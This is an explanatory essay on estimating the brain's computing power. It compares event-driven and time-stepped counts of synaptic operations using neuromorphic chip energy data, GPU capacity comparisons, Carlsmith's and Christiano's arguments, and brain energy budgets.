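Many papers on spiking networks estimate energy by multiplying the number of synaptic events by 0.9 picojoules (0.9 × 10^-12 joules), the energy of one addition on an older type of chip. Oh and Lee estimate that an event on Loihi 2 uses about 23 picojoules, mainly because the chip has to read a weight from memory.

Researchers recalculated the energy use of a spiking network that classifies images, which its developers had reported as 4.5 millijoules per image. Counting events as a chip would process them raises the estimate to 8.5 millijoules, and using the chip's energy per event raises it to 185. Adding neuron updates and messages brings it to 249. The network needs 164 chips, and including the power they draw whether or not they are working brings the total to 353 millijoules, 78 times the original estimate.

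These results come from a model, not from measurements. Oh and Lee adjusted their model to fit one measured workload on Loihi 2. The model agreed reasonably well with a second workload, but for a third it underestimated the power used by the chip's activity by a factor of 11 to 22. Their totals may therefore be too low for some tasks.

In measured Loihi 2 workloads, the chip drew 58 to 88% of its power regardless of activity. This constant power draw matters most when few spikes occur. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) gives the original Loihi's energy as 23.6 picojoules per spike, apparently at a single synapse, plus about 1 watt of system overhead. At a billion such events per second, the events themselves use 0.024 watts, and including the overhead raises the energy per event from about 24 picojoules to about 1,000.

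Published figures for energy per event are therefore hard to compare. *LOKI* (2025) reports 0.266 picojoules for a small accelerator for spiking networks, about two million times less than the figure for SpiNNaker 1. But the LOKI figure comes from a simulated circuit with layers of 256 neurons, while the SpiNNaker figure includes all the power a complete machine draws from the wall.

A chip can also save energy by finishing sooner. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), Loihi 2 ran a model of the worm's nervous system 1,211 times faster than the simulator NEURON did on a small Nvidia computer. It drew a little over half the power and used less than 0.05% of the energy, mostly because it finished sooner. The chip and the program both differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from skipping idle synapses.

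#### The same neuron with and without a clock

Marostica, Carpegna and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods more directly in *Energy-Efficient Digital Design*. They designed six versions of one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The clock-driven versions update the neuron's voltage at every time step, while the event-driven versions defer updates in hardware and use a lookup table for the decay.

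Event-driven versions took less time and energy than clock-driven ones when spikes were rare. The advantage shrank as input became denser, and with enough spikes the event-driven neuron could be slower. Unexpectedly, the version that received each spike as an address drew more power when fewer of its inputs were active, probably because its control circuits used more power than it saved by skipping arithmetic. The event-driven version with a full multiplier also needed the most circuitry, and the researchers found no design that was clearly best.

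The power figures come from simulations of the circuits and leave out 106 milliwatts of constant power, which was the same for every version. Including it would favour whichever version finished first. The neurons also had only eight inputs. A cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses at 1 Hz receives input in almost every millisecond, which puts it at the dense end of the comparison. The results therefore support updating such neurons on a clock, but provide little evidence on whether to skip their idle synapses.

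### When a dense network uses less energy

A spiking network usually needs several time steps to produce an answer, while an ordinary artificial network can do it in one pass. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by pairing each spiking network with an ordinary one of the same structure. If the spiking network runs for T steps, each neuron can send between zero and T spikes, so the ordinary network's activations need enough bits to represent T + 1 values.

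Considering only the arithmetic in a large network, the spiking version uses less energy roughly when

T × s < k × (1 − z)

Here s is the fraction of inputs that spike at each step, k is the energy of a multiply-add divided by that of an addition, and z is the fraction of zeros in the ordinary network. The full model also includes the energy used to read weights, move data and update neurons. With typical settings for a neuromorphic chip, a five-step spiking network uses less energy than the ordinary network only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs spike at each step. The limit is about 8% with three steps and about 30% with one, though these two figures assume more precise weights.

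Sending spikes one at a time also becomes wasteful as activity rises. Each spike needs an address and its own route through the chip, which takes 3 picojoules in the model, compared with 0.25 picojoules per bit for sending every input in a fixed order. Once more than about 12 to 17% of inputs spike at each step, sending every input, including the zeros, takes less energy.

In tests of an image classifier on a simple set of pictures, the spiking version used 1% less energy than the non-spiking version when it ran for three time steps, but 41% more with five and 124% more with seven. On a harder set, it used 26% more with three steps. These figures combine measured network activity with the energy model's assumptions about hardware.

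A synapse that receives one spike per second is active in only 0.1% of 1-millisecond steps, far below all of these limits. But a brain may take many more steps to produce an answer. Multiplying each limit by the number of steps gives a more useful threshold of about 0.25 to 0.3 spikes per input for each answer. If recognising an image takes 100 milliseconds, a synapse at 1 Hz receives an average of 0.1 spikes in that time, still below the threshold. If a task takes one second, the synapse receives an average of one spike, well above the threshold. This calculation extends the model far beyond the five steps its authors examined most closely, and it assumes that an ordinary network of the same size could do the task in one pass.

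### Comparing 10^14 events with a chip's advertised peak

Nvidia's advertised peak for the RTX 4090 is about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. If each synaptic event takes one FLOP, two such cards seem to be enough for the 10^14 events per second that event-driven accounting gives for 10^14 synapses at 1 Hz. At the speed GeNN reached on the cortical model, the same number of events would take about 28,000 cards and 7 megawatts, even before adding anything for communication between them. The comparison with the peak breaks down under any of these conditions:

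- **The program multiplies by zeros.** With 1-millisecond steps, it performs at least 10^17 multiply-adds per second, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A full matrix would need far more, since most pairs of neurons have no connection.
- **Memory is too small or too slow.** At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of about 4,000 cards. If delivering a spike moves 32 bytes, as Bossard and colleagues assume, 10^14 events per second would use the full memory speed of about 3,000 cards.
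- **Neurons update on a clock.** The event count leaves out these updates, which can take more arithmetic than the synapses do.
- **Chips spend much of their time waiting.** They may wait for messages from other chips, for the slowest core to finish a step, or for a new GPU program to start.
- **The peak assumes a special format.** Some advertised figures are for very low precision or for weights in the 2:4 pattern, which a brain model may not be able to use.

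The event count can still be right as an answer to Carlsmith's question, which assumes suitable software and adequate memory. But anyone who uses his answer to decide how many existing chips to buy also needs to account for the software and memory actually available.

A dense machine might also need fewer operations than a step-by-step simulation. If an ordinary network with 10^14 weights could do the brain's work with one pass every 100 milliseconds, it would need 10^15 multiply-adds per second. That is ten times the event count at 1 Hz, but a hundredth of what updating every synapse each millisecond would take. Such a network could also use tensor cores, which are much better suited to regular matrix multiplication than to scattered spikes. Nobody knows whether one pass every 100 milliseconds would be enough.

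## Does simulation cost measure what the brain computes?

Updating every synapse each millisecond takes at least 10^17 multiply-adds per second. If a dense network could do the brain's work with 10^15, that work wouldn't require the larger number, though researchers might still need to simulate synapses to study how the brain works. Neither number would measure what the brain does with its energy.

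People use estimates of the brain's computing power to answer three questions: how much computation is enough for the brain's tasks, how much it takes to imitate the brain's mechanism, and how much computation the brain itself spends energy on. Event-driven and time-stepped accounting both measure the computation needed for imitation, and applying them to the brain's tasks or energy use requires further assumptions.

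### Two estimates for one retina

Doing a task and imitating a mechanism can require very different amounts of computation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated what a computer would need to replace the retina. For each of the retina's million output cells, he counted ten detections of an edge or a movement per second and 100 calculations per detection, for a total of 10^9 calculations per second. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes that these cells produce. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks would take 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which is 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

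Moravec's figure is probably too low, since the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates motion. The networks may be much larger than necessary. Carlsmith scales both estimates up by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million, depending on whether he compares the retina with the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. For the whole brain, Moravec's method gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, and the networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The lower range includes the usual event-driven totals and the higher range includes the time-stepped totals, although neither method counts anything at a synapse.

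### Why "equivalent to the brain" has no single answer

Carlsmith expected to find an accepted meaning for the brain's FLOP/s, but concluded there probably isn't one. The phrase could mean the least computation that would do the brain's tasks by any method, but studying one brain doesn't reveal the most efficient method. It could also mean the computation used by the first human-built system to do those tasks. That would be the most useful number for forecasting AI, but it depends on what engineers invent.

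Many people seem to have in mind a program that does the brain's tasks the way the brain does them, but it is hard to decide how close the resemblance has to be. One program might divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, and do everything else as efficiently as possible. Another might simulate every molecule in the brain. Carlsmith found no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

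The same problem arises with machines that we understand completely. The 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, can run the video game Donkey Kong. A program that plays the game the way the 6502 does might reproduce the chip's transistors, the logic gates they form, or only the additions that the gates perform. All three programs would represent the chip accurately, but each would require a different amount of computation.

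### Testing the method on a chip

Paul Christiano suggested testing any definition of the brain's FLOP/s by applying it to a computer. The definition should give the number of FLOP/s the computer actually performs.

Carlsmith tries this on Nvidia's V100, a GPU with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP for each transistor at each tick:

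2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

The estimate includes transistors that do nothing during a tick, which seems to count against time-stepped accounting. But counting only the transistors that switch doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith cites about 3,000 transistors for a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and more than 20,000 for 32-bit numbers. At full speed the V100 performs about 10^5 FLOPs per tick. If each FLOP switches between 3,000 and 20,000 transistors once, 1.5 to 10% of the chip's transistors switch at each tick.

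| What is counted as one FLOP | Count per tick | Estimated FLOP/s | Multiple of real capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transistor | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^19 | 200,000 |
| Every switch, at 20,000 per FLOP | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^18 | 20,000 |
| Every switch, at 3,000 per FLOP | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^17 | 3,000 |
| Every actual FLOP | 10^5 | 10^14 | 1 |

The switching figures are rough because they leave out memory and control circuits, which also switch, and assume that every transistor in a multiplier switches each time. If only a tenth switched, the estimate would still be 300 to 2,000 times too high. Counting events would give the right answer only if a single transistor could perform a whole FLOP.

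Most of the error therefore comes from treating a transistor as the unit of computation. The same problem might arise with the brain. Counting events instead of time steps lowers the count for synapses at least 1,000-fold, a bigger reduction than on the chip, because synapses are idle much more of the time. But if a synaptic event is more like one transistor switching than like an addition, the event-driven total could still be thousands of times too high. It could also be too low, if a synapse does something that takes a computer many FLOPs. The comparison with the V100 doesn't show which is true.

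Simulating the 6502 chip also took far more computation than the chip itself performed. One project simulated it transistor by transistor at about 1 kilohertz, a thousandth of its original speed, on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz. Each clock cycle of the 6502 therefore took about a million cycles of the newer computer. The overhead may have been larger, because Carlsmith quotes an account that describes the newer computer as perhaps two million times faster than the original. A simulation that still ran 1,000 times slower than the chip would then involve 2 × 10^9 times as much work.

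Carlsmith considers one definition that passes Christiano's check. It measures a machine by the fewest FLOP/s needed for the hardest useful task that a perfect programmer could make the machine perform. For a V100, this gives about 10^14 FLOP/s. Applying the definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person probably does, and rebuilding their neurons into a different device probably doesn't, but the line between them is unclear.

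### How much a silent millisecond conveys

Even when no spike arrives, the receiving neuron gets a little information, because a spike could have arrived. Information theory puts a number on this. If a neuron spikes with probability p in each millisecond, that millisecond conveys on average at most

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

At 1 Hz, the probability p of a spike in any given millisecond is 0.001, and the neuron conveys at most 0.0114 bits per millisecond, or about 11 bits per second. The single spike accounts for about 10 of those bits, and the 999 silent milliseconds account for the other 1.4. To convey 1 bit per millisecond, or 1,000 bits per second, the neuron would have to spike in half of all milliseconds, at 500 Hz. Real neurons convey less than the maximum for their firing rate because their spikes are noisy and partly predictable from earlier ones.

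A particular silence can convey more information. If a spike had a 50% chance of arriving at some moment, its absence conveys one bit. But a neuron that averages 1 Hz can have at most two such moments per second.

For 10^11 neurons firing at 1 Hz, the total is about 1.4 × 10^11 bytes per second, counting each spike once however many synapses it reaches. That is close to Christiano's rough figure of 10^11 for short-distance communication in the brain, and about a seventh of the speed at which a V100 reads its memory. This is a good reason for a simulator to send messages only when neurons spike.

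A neuron may still be computing while it is silent, because a computation can use any number of operations to produce a short answer. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, takes about 10^10 FLOPs per image by Carlsmith's figures. Its answer, one of 1,000 categories, conveys at most 10 bits, so it performs about a billion FLOPs for each bit. Similarly, a neuron might need 1,000 firing decisions, and a lot of work in its dendrites, to produce its 11 bits per second.

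Christiano suggests another way to estimate computation from communication. If two machines are about equally good at moving information, a reasonable first guess is that they are about equally good at computing. By his estimates, the V100 moves information at least as fast as the brain, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher figure. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would have 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The first comparison favours a total near the event-driven range and the second a total near the time-stepped range, so this kind of analogy can't decide between them.

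### What the brain's energy pays for

The brain's steady energy use might seem to favour time-stepped accounting, because a brain that uses energy continuously may also compute continuously. Raichle (2015) writes in *The restless brain* that performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%.

To test this, we need to separate the energy use that spikes cause from the energy neurons would use anyway. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did so for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They calculated how many ions cross the membrane in each process and how much ATP the cell needs to pump them back. According to the review *Synapses*, they assumed an average firing rate of 4 Hz and based the energy of a spike on the giant axons of squid, which waste more energy than mammalian axons. Howarth and colleagues corrected the energy of a spike in a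 2012 budget for the cortex, which also included housekeeping such as making proteins and fats.

| Use of energy | Attwell and Laughlin, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes travelling through the neuron | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| Synapses | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 15% |
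| Housekeeping | not included | not included | 25% |

The classic energy budgets may need further correction. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that measured spikes let in only 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum, and that the budgets may have underestimated the energy that synapses use to recycle the packets that hold transmitter.

*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes Howarth and colleagues' total for signalling as 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules per neuron per second. Based on the shares in the table, each spike uses about 4.4 × 10^8 molecules, including its effects at synapses. Resting voltage and housekeeping use about 1.2 × 10^9 per second, whether or not the neuron fires. Spikes use the same amount at a firing rate of about 2.7 Hz. They account for 60% of the energy at 4 Hz and 27% at 1 Hz. The share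 of energy that neurons use continuously therefore depends on the firing rate, which is also the main uncertainty in event-driven accounting.

The evidence conflicts on how much of the human brain's energy goes to spikes. Lennie, who estimates a low firing rate, attributes 13% to them. Raichle cites budgets in which 60 to 80% of the brain's energy goes to recycling transmitter that spikes release, though he advises caution about the basis for these budgets. If that share and Lennie's figure for energy per spike are both right for the cortex, cortical neurons fire at about 0.7 to 1 Hz, which is still within the range that Carlsmith uses. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* likewise estimates that energy unrelated to signalling is only about a quarter of the energy for signalling, in both rats and humans.

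If spikes do use most of the energy, event-driven accounting would predict steady consumption. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, the total hardly varies from one moment to the next, even though each synapse uses energy in bursts. A small increase in energy use during a task means that the total number of spikes changes little, and it doesn't show that a synapse does anything between spikes.

Even if the brain uses most of its energy continuously, that energy may not go toward computing. Pumps have to replace the ions that leak across a neuron's membrane so that the neuron can respond to the next input. Computer chips also draw power while they wait. The comparison isn't exact, because the leak helps the neuron process its inputs by making the effect of old ones fade, and a simulation has to calculate that fading. But the brain uses energy the whole time the effect is fading, while a program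 can often calculate a long stretch of it with one exponential. The energy a process uses can therefore be a poor measure of the computation needed to simulate it.

The energy budget doesn't rule out continuous computing either. Twenty watts is the energy of about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, or 200 molecules per millisecond for each of 10^15 synapses. In Lennie's budget, a spike uses about 137,000 molecules at each synapse it reaches. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If so, the brain could match up to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is more than the usual time-stepped total.

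The physical limit on erasing information is even higher. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Landauer's principle doesn't prove this, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing information.

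The limit would be much tighter if only a small part of the energy went to computing. Levy and Calvert, in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, assign 0.1 watts to computation in the human cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. At ten ATP molecules per FLOP, 0.1 watts would support 10^17 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse in the cortex each millisecond would require about three times that rate, based on Lennie's synapse count. This is weak evidence against time-stepped accounting, since a threefold difference is small compared with the uncertainty in Christiano's figure. The comparison also relies on a definition of computation that excludes spikes and transmitter release.

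Energy is a poor measure of operations because most of the energy in Levy and Calvert's budget moves signals from place to place, which a FLOP count leaves out. Chips have the same imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

### Many neurons for one variable

Both accountings assume that every neuron and synapse must be modeled separately, which may not be true. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that many neurons encode the same variable, most likely because one alone would be too unreliable. Digital computers don't have that problem, so if 100 neurons represent one variable and all of them connect to 100 neurons that represent another, a program might replace the 10,000 synapses with a single connection.

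Recordings from living brains support this idea. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Wärnberg and Kumar, which suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Suppose such a network has 5,000 neurons with 1,000 local synapses each, firing at 1 Hz. Event-driven accounting gives 5 × 10^6 synaptic operations per second and time-stepped accounting gives 5 × 10^9. A time-stepped model that updated ten variables every millisecond, each from a weighted sum of all ten, would need only 10^5 multiply-adds per second, even though it would skip no updates.

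That is probably too optimistic. Animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, which may involve fewer variables than ordinary life does. The same neurons may also represent different variables at other times, and a model of the whole brain would have to include them all. Carlsmith didn't work out a total, but says he would investigate the subject first if he had more time. He thinks less than 10^13 FLOP/s could plausibly be enough for a model that doesn't represent every neuron.

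Merging neurons would also bring the two counts closer together. A single neuron that fires at 1 Hz is silent in 99.9% of milliseconds, but 100 such neurons together produce a spike every 10 milliseconds on average. If a program treats them as one unit and updates that unit's connections whenever any of them fires, skipping the silent steps reduces the number of updates by a factor of about 10, compared with 1,000 for a single neuron, and it makes almost no difference for groups of 1,000 neurons or more.
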